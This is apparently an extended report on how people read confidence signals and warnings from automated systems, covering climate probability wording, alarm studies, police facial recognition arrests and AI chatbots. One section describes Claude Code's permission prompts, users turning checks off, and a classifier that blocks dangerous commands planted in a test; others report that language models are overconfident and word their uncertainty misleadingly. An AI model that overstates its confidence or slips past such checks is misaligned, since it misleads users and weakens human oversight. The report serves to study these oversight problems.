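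Critics also worry that reviewers will lose their skills when a machine handles most cases. None of these studies measured skill loss. The nearest evidence is from Google DeepMind, where unaided raters improved from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and last rounds as they gained practice. If practice helps that much, losing it could hurt reviewers' performance, particularly for trainees who have never learned what an ordinary case looks like. But a reviewer who spends all day on difficult cases may learn more from them than from thousands of easy ones. A designer can reduce the risk by mixing some of the cases the machine has settled into the reviewers' queue, which would also show whether the machine is overconfident.

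Another objection is that reviewers may treat the deferral itself as evidence that an item is harmful. They would be partly right, because with the 7% to 21% band from the earlier example and a base rate of 1%, a deferred item is at least seven times as likely to be harmful as an average one. But at least 79% of deferred items are still harmless, and a reviewer who blocks them all produces the same outcome as refusing them automatically, but more slowly.

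The evidence on whether people treat a deferral as a presumption of guilt is indirect but fairly reassuring. Half of the deferred Serengeti pictures contained an animal, so people who answered "animal" whenever they were told of a deferral would have been right only half the time. Instead, their accuracy rose when they were told. The German radiologists rejected slightly more than half of the alerts they saw, even though an alert suggests a problem much more strongly than a deferral does. But the Serengeti pictures showed no one who could be harmed by a wrong answer, and the radiologists were experts with a clear image in front of them. No one in these studies had to decide whether to trust a stranger whose transaction or application a machine had declined to approve, which is where a presumption of guilt would do the most damage.

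## Whether people understand statements of uncertainty

People who don't act on a qualifier may have misread it, or they may have understood it and decided to ignore it. LeClerc's students who saw a 20% chance of frost and left the roads unsalted may have known what 20% meant. An officer who takes "possible threat" to mean "almost certainly nothing" has misunderstood the message, and better wording might help. To study understanding separately, researchers ask people what a statement means as well as observing what they do.

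### What "very likely" means to readers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, expresses uncertainty in words and gives each phrase an official meaning.

| Phrase | Official probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | over 99% |
| Very likely | over 90% |
| Likely | over 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | under 33% |
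| Very unlikely | under 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | under 1% |

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers pick up these meanings. In the study, 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, a few of them slightly altered. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability it was meant to convey, along with the lowest and highest values it could have meant. One group had no guidance. Another saw the official table and could reopen it at any time.

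Without guidance, only 3% of people gave "very likely" a range wholly within the official one, and only 8% did so for "likely". The table raised these figures to 6% and 16%. This test is strict, because an answer of 60% to 90% for "likely" fails it, and most answers partly overlapped the official range as that one does. But about half the people in each group gave "very unlikely" a range entirely above 10%. When best estimates fell outside the official range, they were always too close to the middle of the scale.

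Three of the sentences were awkwardly worded. They said it was unlikely or very unlikely that something would *not* happen or had *not* happened, which could confuse readers. However, the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase, so the grammar probably isn't the cause.

The table may have helped so little because people don't feel the need to look up a word like "likely". Budescu and his colleagues call this an "illusion of communication", in which writer and reader each assume the other uses the word as they do. A gate whose amber light is explained in a manual will have the same problem.

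### Printing the number beside the word

The obvious remedy is to put the numerical range in the sentence itself. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, with 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. One group read eight IPCC sentences and could consult the table of ranges. The other read them with the range included, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

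The vast majority of people took "very likely" to mean about 70% when the sentence didn't include the numerical range, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) says that printing the range brought people's estimates closer to the official meanings, helped them distinguish the phrases better, and made speakers of different languages agree more about what each phrase meant. For the most extreme phrases, the share of estimates that matched the guidelines roughly doubled.

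Even so, fewer than half of the estimates matched the guidelines for any of the four phrases. This is strange, because the correct answer was printed in brackets in the sentence. Some people may have skipped over the brackets. Others may have understood the sentence but disagreed with it, and given their own opinion about the climate. Similarly, an officer who has opened dozens of harmless bags marked "likely threat" could understand the label but not believe it.

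The other remedy is to change the definitions to fit the way people already talk. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that many organisations have official word lists, which vary greatly, and that researchers have tested only a few. The team based new cut-offs on the everyday meanings Americans gave to the four phrases, then tried them on the Australian and British answers. About 40% of the answers fitted the new definitions, compared with 26% for the panel's definitions.

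Part of that gain is automatic, because the new ranges for the two extreme phrases are wider, so readers' estimates are more likely to fall inside them. Wider ranges are also less informative. If "very likely" covers 80% and up, a reader can't tell whether the risk of error is one in five or one in a hundred.

The panel amended its guidelines partly in response to the 2009 paper, according to *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I* (Shaping Tomorrow's World). In 2016, Budescu was still asking the panel to print a range beside every phrase.

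### Mistaking a probability for a forecast

People can also read the number correctly but mistake what it refers to. A common version of this error is to take a statement about what might happen as a forecast of what will happen. Joslyn, who supervised the road-salting experiments, and her colleagues call this deterministic construal.

In one experiment, people saw a temperature forecast with a bracket showing the range in which the temperature would probably fall. Although a key beside the picture explained the bracket, many people read its top as the daytime high and its bottom as the night-time low, mistaking one uncertain forecast for two firm ones. Similarly, some people take a 30% chance of rain to mean that it will rain over 30% of the region, or for 30% of the day.

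This error is harder to notice than uncertainty about what "likely" means. Someone who is unsure of a word can ask about it, but someone who reads a bracket as a high and a low gets a message that makes sense, so they have no reason to suspect they've misread it. The designer won't find out either, unless somebody asks readers to explain the display in their own words. At a gate, the error would probably be reading an amber light as "a small threat" when it means "a small chance of a threat". An officer who makes that mistake will look for something minor, such as a penknife, and may not consider a bomb.

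### Which percentage to print

Numbers avoid the vagueness of words, but a gate can report several different ones. Du and colleagues, whose airport example introduced the predictive values, tested in an experiment which of these numbers people use best.

Sixty students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while a detector scanned four drone photographs for a person. If it found one, it announced "Danger". The students could report a threat based on the detector alone or switch to the photographs to check, but they couldn't steer while they looked. Each student completed 50 trials with a weak detector (d′ of 1.5) and 50 with a strong one (d′ of 3). Threats appeared in 30% of trials, but the students weren't told this rate.

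A third of the students learned the detector's positive and negative predictive values, a third its overall accuracy, and a third its hit rate and correct-rejection rate (the share of harmless scenes on which it gives no alarm). The figures stayed on screen throughout.

| Figures shown | Values for the weak detector | Silent trials left unchecked, weak / strong detector | Points per trial, weak / strong detector |
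|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 54% and 92% | 84% / 91% | 10.97 / 12.22 |
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 47% / 80% | 10.58 / 12.15 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 87% and 69% | 38% / 60% | 9.93 / 11.38 |

Students who knew the detector's hit and correct-rejection rates scored significantly lower than the other two groups. They found threats about as accurately as the others but steered worse, because they kept leaving the joystick to check scenes the detector had not flagged.

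The reason is that the predictive values tell students directly how far to trust the detector, while the other rates require a calculation. Suppose the weak detector is silent. A student with the predictive values reads that silence is right 92% of the time and keeps steering. A student with the other rates has to work that out. Of 100 scenes, 30 contain a threat, and the detector misses 13% of those, or about 4. The other 70 are harmless, and it stays silent on 69% of them, or about 48. Silence is therefore right in about 48 of 52 cases, or 92%. Nobody does this calculation while steering, and the students couldn't have done it at first because they didn't know that 30% of the scenes contained a threat.

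A student who takes the shortcut of reading the 69% at face value will think that nearly one in three silences is a missed threat, when the true figure is one in 13, and will keep checking. The overall accuracy of 74% also makes silence seem less reliable than it is, because it averages the detector's reliable silences with its unreliable alarms.

But taking the figures at face value can't fully explain how students responded. The strong detector's overall accuracy (90%) and correct-rejection rate (89%) were nearly the same, yet students left 80% of silent trials unchecked when given the first figure and 60% when given the second. Perhaps having to keep two rates apart made people cautious. All of them had shown beforehand that they could calculate the figures they were given from an example, so knowing the definition of a hit rate evidently isn't enough to make it useful.

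Du and colleagues treat the negative predictive value as the ideal rate of reliance, so a student told "92%" should check 8% of silent scenes. This ideal is wrong because nothing distinguishes the one silent scene in 13 that hides a threat. Checking a random 8% would be probability matching, which is as poor a strategy here as it was at the chemical plant. The scores are better evidence than closeness to this supposed ideal, and scores with the predictive values did not differ significantly from scores with the overall accuracy. The choice of figures also had no significant effect on trust or on how people responded to alarms.

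Overall accuracy probably did well only because threats were common. Where threats are rare, as at an airport, an officer who knows only a scanner's overall accuracy will greatly overestimate the chance that an alarm signals a real threat.

### What people infer from an AI's explanation

A chatbot usually doesn't state a numerical confidence, so the reader has to judge from the wording how far to believe an answer. The model often produces more information about its confidence than the reader sees. For example, when it answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and these probabilities track its accuracy fairly well.

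Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the models' internal confidence with what readers inferred. Across six experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, with explanations, and generally overestimated the chance that each answer was correct.

The readers were also poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the model's internal confidence was higher for the correct one about 75% to 78% of the time. The readers' confidence was higher for the correct one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

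The second finding is more convincing than the first. The researchers chose questions across the range of model confidence to vary the difficulty, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. People used to chatbots that do better on everyday questions could reasonably have expected higher accuracy. But unusually hard questions don't explain why readers could hardly tell which answers were wrong.

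Next, the researchers varied the explanations. Some began with "I am not sure", some with "I am somewhat sure" and some with "I am sure", and they came in three lengths. People's confidence followed the wording closely, so they at least ranked the phrases correctly. Long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, also inspired more confidence than short ones, and short ones more than bare statements of about nine words. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers may treat length as evidence because it is easy to see and feels like effort.

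The researchers then kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were much closer to the truth, and readers were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The analysis used existing answers rather than a new trial, but it suggests that a developer could close much of the gap just by making the model's wording match its internal confidence.

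Better understanding didn't lead to better decisions, however. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also gave their own answers, and these were no more accurate when the wording matched. Most people didn't know enough to improve on the model's answers, so they needed another source of information to make use of a warning that an answer was uncertain. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

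### "I'm not sure, but" and "It's not clear, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use the internet. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one group, half of these answers began with a personal hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", and for another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but".

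| | AI, no hedges | AI, personal hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Answered correctly | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |

Personal hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and increased accuracy, compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording matters.

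The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy when compared directly. The only clear difference was that people wanted to use the system less if it said "I". People in the impersonal group agreed with 71% of hedged answers and 85% of unhedged ones. That drop was significant and larger than the one in the personal group (from 80% to 73%), so people evidently noticed and understood "It's not clear".

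The researchers placed the hedges at random on right and wrong answers, so the hedges carried no information about which answers were right. They raised accuracy because this AI was no more accurate than a coin toss, and people did better when they relied on it less and on a web search more. People who never saw the AI were the most accurate. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten, random hedges could easily have made people less accurate.

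Small changes of wording can still matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after each of several dozen opening phrases. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's". Few writers would see much difference between the last two. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the 32-point gap may be a difference of eight people.

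### Whether newer models change the picture

The chatbots in these experiments are now old, but more recent studies have tested parts of the pattern, and most of those parts seem to hold.

Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that commercially available models are still overconfident on average. They are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Even a reader who understands "90% sure" perfectly will therefore be misled most on hard questions, where help matters most.

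Models also use hedges differently from people. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings of 115 expressions of uncertainty and used them to interpret hedges written by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. In seven of eight tests, the human ratings predicted correct answers better than chance. The ratings did worse than chance in the eighth, which used GPT-4o's answers to school mathematics problems. The models often wrote "possible" about answers that deserved more confidence than a human reader would give them.

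The researchers' remedy is to give each expression the probability that best fits how often the model is right when using that expression. This makes the hedges more useful to software that has the new table. A human reader would have to learn a separate set of meanings for each model, and the climate panel's experience with a single table isn't encouraging.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which a statement of uncertainty about a whole AI answer reduced people's confidence in their own final answers, so people still take such statements seriously. But none of these newer studies repeats Steyvers and colleagues' comparison with a current model, and the size of today's gap between models' knowledge and what readers infer about it is uncertain.

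### A percentage on a student's essay

Teachers who use AI-writing detectors have to interpret a score that could damage a student's reputation. Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities use, added AI detection in 2023. Its report shows a percentage, which the company defines as the share of the essay's prose that the software judges to be AI-written.

A score of 40% therefore doesn't mean a 40% chance that the student cheated. Readers may mistake a share of the text for a probability, which is the reverse of mistaking the probability in a rain forecast for a share of the region. A teacher who makes this mistake could dismiss a score of 30% as "probably innocent", although the software has attributed nearly a third of the essay to AI. Another could treat 100% as certainty, when it only means that the software flagged all of the text and could be wrong about all of it. The percentage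 also doesn't show whether the teacher had allowed students to use AI.

Turnitin has also claimed that it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of human-written documents, counting a document as flagged only if it scores 20% or more. This is a false-alarm rate, the kind of figure Du's students handled worst. It means that fewer than ten of every thousand honest essays would be wrongly flagged. The teacher needs to know what share of flagged essays are honest, and that depends on how many students use AI, which the teacher doesn't know.

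Soon after the launch, Turnitin reported that false alarms were more common at low scores and put an asterisk beside any score below 20%. In 2024 it removed the number, so a result between 1% and 19% now appears as an asterisk alone, with no highlighted passages. This seems sensible, because 12% of a short essay may be only a few sentences, and printing the score to the nearest percentage point makes weak evidence look like a measurement.

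But the asterisk is also a qualifier, and readers have to look up what it means. A teacher who doesn't look it up may read it as a clean result or as a hint of guilt, and can't tell whether the score is 2% or 19%. The student can't explain how they wrote a passage if none is highlighted.

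## When people ignore warnings and qualifiers

People can understand a qualifier and still ignore it, as when a teacher knows what Turnitin's asterisk means but accuses the student anyway. Some people don't read the qualifier when it appears, like a user who clicks "approve" for the fiftieth time without looking. Others discount it, meaning that they read it and decide it is probably wrong or unimportant. Others believe it but go ahead because the pressure of a manager, a queue or an unsolved crime matters more to them at that moment.

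A log of ignored warnings doesn't show whether people failed to notice a warning or read it and didn't believe it. These problems need different remedies. Larger type may help with the first, but it won't help with the second.

### Prompts that people stop reading

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file on the user's computer. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which gives "approval fatigue" as a reason for replacing them. People who have to approve one action after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. Psychologists call the general process habituation, in which the response to a signal weakens as the signal keeps recurring without consequence.

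The approval rate had reached 97% by August 2026, when Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly careful user will approve the other 99.9%.

For a test Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

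Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, because 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on, though the decline does look like habituation. The testers may have brought a habit of approving prompts from other work. They also had little to lose, since they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, and some may have read the command and not cared. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. If the position wasn't random, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers.

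However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with danger, but they show that the same users will read a request that comes up less often and concerns something they have an opinion about.

Many users also got rid of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely.

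Anthropic's alternative is a classifier that checks each action and blocks the risky ones. The company released it as an option in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it the default on most individual and team plans in August. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test (89%). The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so using both would have caught only 89.6%.

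Anthropic sells the product and wants agents to work for hours without interruption, so it had an interest in this result. An independent replication would be useful. The baseline was also people clicking through prompts in a study, which is a low standard. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### When ignoring an alarm makes sense

People who discount an alarm have noticed it and judged, often correctly, that it isn't worth acting on. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments on this with 256 students, using the same simulated chemical plant as the later Berlin studies.

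In the first experiment, 56 students ordered chemicals while an alarm system checked containers for faults. They couldn't inspect the containers themselves. The alarm had the same hit rate (80%) and false-alarm rate (40%) for everyone. The researchers varied only the proportion of faulty containers, from 5% in one group to 81% in another, which raised the PPV from 10% to 90%. After the students practised, the researchers told them how often the alarm was right.

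The table shows what they did in the last 100 trials. "Nearly all" means at least 90% of alarms.

| PPV | Students | Ignored nearly all | Answered some | Answered nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 30% | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 70% or 90% | 21 | 0 | 5 | 16 |

People therefore obeyed the same machine in one plant and ignored it in another, only because faults were more common in the first. A manufacturer who tests an alarm where faults are frequent could be badly misled about how people will respond to it elsewhere.

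Both errors again lost the same number of points, so ignoring the alarm was the best policy at any PPV below 50%. At a PPV of 30%, a student who ignored every alarm would be right 70% of the time. The students who answered only some alarms in that group answered 47% of them on average, and could expect to be right

0.47 × 0.30 + 0.53 × 0.70 ≈ 51%

of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. That is the price of probability matching. Manzey and colleagues think these students found it hard to ignore an alarm altogether and settled on a compromise. Most of them answered even more often than matching would require.

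Ignoring alarms also saved time. Students whose alarms had a PPV of 50% or less completed more orders than those with more trustworthy alarms.

This changes if a miss is ten times as bad as a needless repair, because the cut-off then falls to 9%. At a PPV of 30%, the five students who ignored nearly everything would be making a serious mistake. At 10%, answering would barely be worthwhile, and the time it takes could easily make ignoring the alarms the better choice. The drug-interaction alerts that justified action only one time in eleven are close to the 10% case. A doctor who overrides most of them isn't necessarily careless, and a high override rate alone doesn't show whether the problem is the doctors or the alerts.

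The cry-wolf effect can thus be a reasonable response to a bad alarm. It becomes a problem when people keep discounting an alarm they should trust more. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, gave students in Tel Aviv an aid that was right 90% of the time and better at the task than they were. The students followed it less than they should have. Those who learned after each decision whether they had been right followed it more and performed better. Outside the laboratory, people often don't get such feedback, and without it they can't discover that an alarm they ignored was true.

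Some people respond to a poor alarm by watching it more closely. *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2012) reports a flight simulation in which even an alarm that was only 69% reliable improved performance on the task it supported, compared with having no alarm. But its users had to put more attention into that task, and they did relatively worse at another one. A designer who measured only the first task would have missed the effect on the second.

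### What a chance to check changes

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students check a container before deciding. A check always gave the right answer but took about eight seconds, during which the student couldn't order chemicals.

Students almost stopped ignoring alarms. When 10% or 30% of alarms were true, they checked nearly all of them, and only two of the 32 students in those groups ignored more than half. Their responses to alarms were correct 98% of the time when 10% of alarms were true, but only 87% when 90% were true, because they often trusted the more reliable alarms without checking.

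The two groups faced the same uncertainty. Following an alarm that is right 90% of the time carries a 10% risk of a needless repair, and ignoring an alarm that is right 10% of the time carries a 10% risk of a missed fault. Students accepted the first risk much more readily, even though the penalties were equal. They may have assumed, as people ordinarily would, that a missed fault at a chemical plant is worse than a needless repair, or people may feel less to blame for a mistake made by following the alarm.

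Constant checking of poor alarms, which Manzey and colleagues call "over-checking", seems to have been excessive only for the worst alarm, going by the experiment's own scoring. Across the three groups with a PPV of 50% or less, students completed about 14 fewer orders than similar groups in the first experiment, a loss of about 21 points. At a PPV of 10%, checking every alarm prevented about four misses, worth 16 points, so it was slightly wasteful. At 30%, it prevented about 14 misses, worth nearly 60 points. These figures are rough because they compare different students, but they suggest people were right to check alarms that were false 70% of the time.

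The other two experiments, with 60 students in each, made checking less attractive. Doubling the length of a check to about 14 seconds had little effect, and only three of the 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. Adding a second task, opening and closing valves in the right order, had a larger effect. With this extra task, students ignored most alarms at a PPV of 10% and followed most of them without checking at 70%.

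The extra job also made people less likely to check green lights when those became less reliable. In the second experiment, when the share of green lights that were correct fell from 98% to 93%, students without the extra job went from checking none of them to checking about 40%. With the extra job, they checked only about 9%.

A supervisor who wants people to check doubtful alarms should therefore probably worry more about those people's other duties than about the few seconds each check takes. However, the students could settle any doubt completely by checking, which is rarely possible at work. People may stop checking much sooner if a check takes eight seconds and only partly settles the doubt.

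Manzey and colleagues recommend taking the decision away from operators when they cannot check whether an alarm is true. If most alarms are true, the machine might as well respond automatically. If most are false but missing a true one would be disastrous, operators should be required to respond to every alarm, as airline pilots are when their collision-avoidance system tells them to climb or descend.

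### How a lead becomes an arrest

Police facial recognition comes with some of the plainest qualifiers of any automated system, and officers have repeatedly ignored them. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown suspect, and the software searches a database of photographs, often mug shots, for the most similar faces. It can return names even if the offender isn't in the database, in which case every name is wrong. Police departments therefore commonly tell officers to treat a match as a lead, not an identification.

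The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined 23 American police departments with detailed records. Fifteen of them had arrested people after a facial recognition match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own rules. It also counted at least eight wrongful arrests. Police could probably have avoided most of these by taking basic steps such as checking an alibi.

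The figure of 15 in 23 counts departments where officers ignored the qualifier at least once, among those whose records were good enough to tell. It doesn't mean that officers ignore the qualifier two-thirds of the time. News reports also leave out officers who investigate a match, find nothing and drop it, so the cases show how qualifiers fail but can't be used to estimate how often.

Christopher Gatlin's case involved an unusual number of warnings. After two men beat a security guard at a station near St. Louis, detectives searched for one attacker using a blurred image of a face half hidden by a hood and a surgical mask. The city's policy called the results "nonscientific" and said they "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision". The manual said images needed to be of high quality. Amazon, which made the software, told Biometric Update that its terms of service forbid police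 to use its face comparison in criminal investigations (*Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*).

The detectives did look for more evidence by showing the victim a lineup of six photographs, but he had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. He first leaned towards another man, and an officer steered him until he chose Gatlin. Gatlin spent more than a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. When Gatlin's lawyer questioned the lead detective in court, he said he did not believe the lineup was a reliable way to identify a suspect.

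He gave that answer years later, so it doesn't prove what he thought at the time. But he had struggled for months to solve a brutal assault, and the judge described the detective who ran the lineup as "over zealous" to resolve it. An officer in that position can believe the warning and still want an arrest enough to accept very weak evidence as satisfying it.

A lineup is weak evidence after a face search, even when police run it properly, because the software selects people who look like the offender and a witness may mistake an innocent lookalike for him. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the suspect has a 40% chance of being guilty and that witnesses pick the real offender 60% of the time. If police had found the suspect through a tip, witnesses might pick him 10% of the time if he were innocent, and an identification would raise the chance of guilt from 40% to 80%. If a face search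 found him and witnesses pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, an identification raises the chance only to 44%.

Officers may believe they have followed the rule about independent evidence when a witness picks out the person the software matched, even though the witness is mostly responding to the same resemblance. WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026) reports that a witness also picked out Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom software had labelled a 93% match for the suspect in a crime 300 miles from his home. Detroit has closed this gap by barring police from making an arrest based on a lineup that came out of a face search, according to White's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*. Officers are much less likely to think they have followed this rule when they haven't than they are with a rule that tells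 them to find corroboration.

The 93% similarity score in Dillon's case probably made things worse. Such a score measures how alike two images are, not the chance that they show the same person, let alone that the person committed the crime. Even a correct match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. Jason Vernau spent three days in a Miami jail after software correctly identified him in a bank's video. He had been cashing a legitimate cheque, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip.

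### Qualifiers that get lost on the way

A judge who signs an arrest warrant could catch such errors, but may never see the qualifier. In Gatlin's case, the police complaint said only that he "has been identified". In Florence, Kentucky, police policy didn't allow a match to establish probable cause without further investigation. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, a detective there still sought the arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio over a fraudulent cheque, and swore that he had found Osorio's mug shot "using investigative tools". Osorio had been at work in Nebraska.

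The Washington Post had already reported that officers in Florence made four arrests without independent corroboration, and the local prosecutor had defended their use of "common sense". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit against the detective proceed.

Each person who passes such a result on can make it sound more certain. The software produces a possible match, the detective writes "identified", and the judge reads a sworn statement about a suspect. The judge can't consider the uncertainty because nobody mentioned it. Adding a question to the warrant form about how police found the suspect might fix this, but clearer wording on the detective's screen wouldn't.

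A pending lawsuit in North Dakota allows a rough comparison of two police departments. Angela Lipps spent nearly six months in jail after Fargo police relied on a facial recognition match in a bank-theft case, though she lived 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that, according to her complaint, the software's makers and state policy both warned against relying on a match alone. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, citing Fox News's account of the complaint, reports that police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. These are one side's allegations, reported second-hand. If they are right, the two departments had the same match and similar warnings but did opposite things, so the difference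 must lie in how each department worked.

The clearest description of pressure to act on alerts comes from the Peppermill Casino in Reno, which used facial recognition to spot people it had banned. A former guard declared under oath that close to half of the alerts were false, often enough for staff to joke about it, while the casino's security director put the rate at about 10%. Guards were under constant pressure to make arrests based on the alerts, according to testimony described in Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. If the guard is right, his colleagues had noticed the errors and didn't trust the system, but still acted on its alerts because their employer expected them to.

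Police arrested one of the casino's customers, Jason Killinger, although he carried a valid driving licence in another name. The arresting officer suspected that he had conspired with someone at the licensing office, and the officer's sergeant said to arrest him and check his identity with fingerprints. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer later testified that an arrest based on facial recognition needed corroboration and that he had none. He may have learned of this requirement only after the arrest, since the department had no policy on the software. His theory about the licence suggests that he trusted the software too much, and pressure may have had little to do with the arrest. The Post found the same confidence elsewhere, including in a police report that called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

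### A warning on everything

The facial recognition policies, like Claude Code's old permission prompts, apply the same warning to every case. A sentence under every AI answer saying that the system can make mistakes is another such warning. It is true and easy to add, but it doesn't help the reader decide which answers to check.

Suppose 10 of every 100 results are wrong and a reader has time to check 20. If every result carries the same standing disclaimer, the reader has to pick 20 at random and will find two errors on average. If the system instead puts a warning on 20 results, including eight of the wrong ones, the reader can check those and find eight errors. The standing disclaimer is in effect an alarm that never stops, with a PPV of 10%. Manzey's students show how people treat such alarms when they can't check them or are too busy to.

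People do respond to warnings that appear on only some items. They did so in the experiment with medical questions, where half of the AI answers shown to one group began with "It's not clear, but". The contrast with the other half probably helped them notice the hedge. No group saw a hedge on every answer, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect depended on that contrast.

Auto mode makes a similar change to approval prompts. Users no longer approve each command. Claude Code may prompt them for approval after the classifier blocks something, and it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A prompt now usually means something looked wrong, so users have more reason to read it. Anthropic's August post doesn't report how often users approve these rarer prompts, which would be the best test of whether users read them.

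In a face search, a case-specific warning might say that the image is too dark or that a mask covers half the face. The St. Louis detectives had a manual with a general rule about image quality, but the software still gave them a list of names. A warning on that particular search would have been harder to overlook, and a refusal to run it would have been even harder to get around.

A system can only give such warnings if it can detect when it is likely to be wrong. Image quality is fairly easy to measure, but lookalikes are harder to detect. The former guard in Reno said he received up to a dozen false matches a day with similarity scores of 100%, sometimes for people who looked nothing like the banned person. A warning shown only at low scores would not have appeared on any of these matches.

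## How well people combine the system's confidence with their own judgement

The former guard in Reno could compare the software's score with the face in front of him. Most people who read a gate's output can likewise look at the bag, the scan or the post themselves. Much of the case for graded outputs depends on how well people combine the output with what they see.

### What an ideal pair could achieve

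Suppose half of all bags are dangerous and both kinds of error are equally bad. An officer working alone has a d′ of 1.5 and is right 77% of the time. A scanner is right 93% of the time, which makes its d′ about 2.95.

If the scanner shows its exact score, the officer does best to average the two readings, giving more weight to the more sensitive judge. This is called optimal weighting. If the officer and the scanner make their mistakes independently, the pair's sensitivity is

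d′ = √(d′person² + d′machine²) = √(1.5² + 2.95²) ≈ 3.3

The table compares this with simpler rules.

| What the officer does | d′ of the pair | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the scanner | 1.5 | 77% |
| Flips a coin whenever they disagree | 2.1 | 85% |
| Defers to the scanner 93% of the time, at random | 2.8 | 92% |
| Always follows the scanner, as the better judge | 2.95 | 93% |
| Makes the best use of a bare "threat" or "clear" | 3.0 | 93.5% |
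| Weights both readings equally | 3.1 | 94% |
| Weights both readings optimally | 3.3 | 95% |

An officer who flips a coin to decide whether to follow the scanner does worse than one who always follows it, because the coin flip rejects good advice as often as bad. To improve on a much better machine, a person needs to know when its verdicts are uncertain. Even an ideal officer improves on the scanner by only half a percentage point if it gives only a verdict, compared with two points if it shows its score.

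The gain also depends on how independent their mistakes are. An officer and a scanner that look at the same X-ray may both misread the same dense laptop. If the noise in their readings were correlated at about 0.5, optimal weighting would give a d′ of 2.95, and the officer would add nothing.

### Blue dots and orange dots

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people's performance with these benchmarks. In three experiments, 113 volunteers at Flinders University in Australia judged whether images had more blue or orange dots. The difference was small, since each dot had a 52% chance of being the main colour. After practising, each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with a decision aid that was right 93% of the time. They knew that figure and got feedback after every answer.

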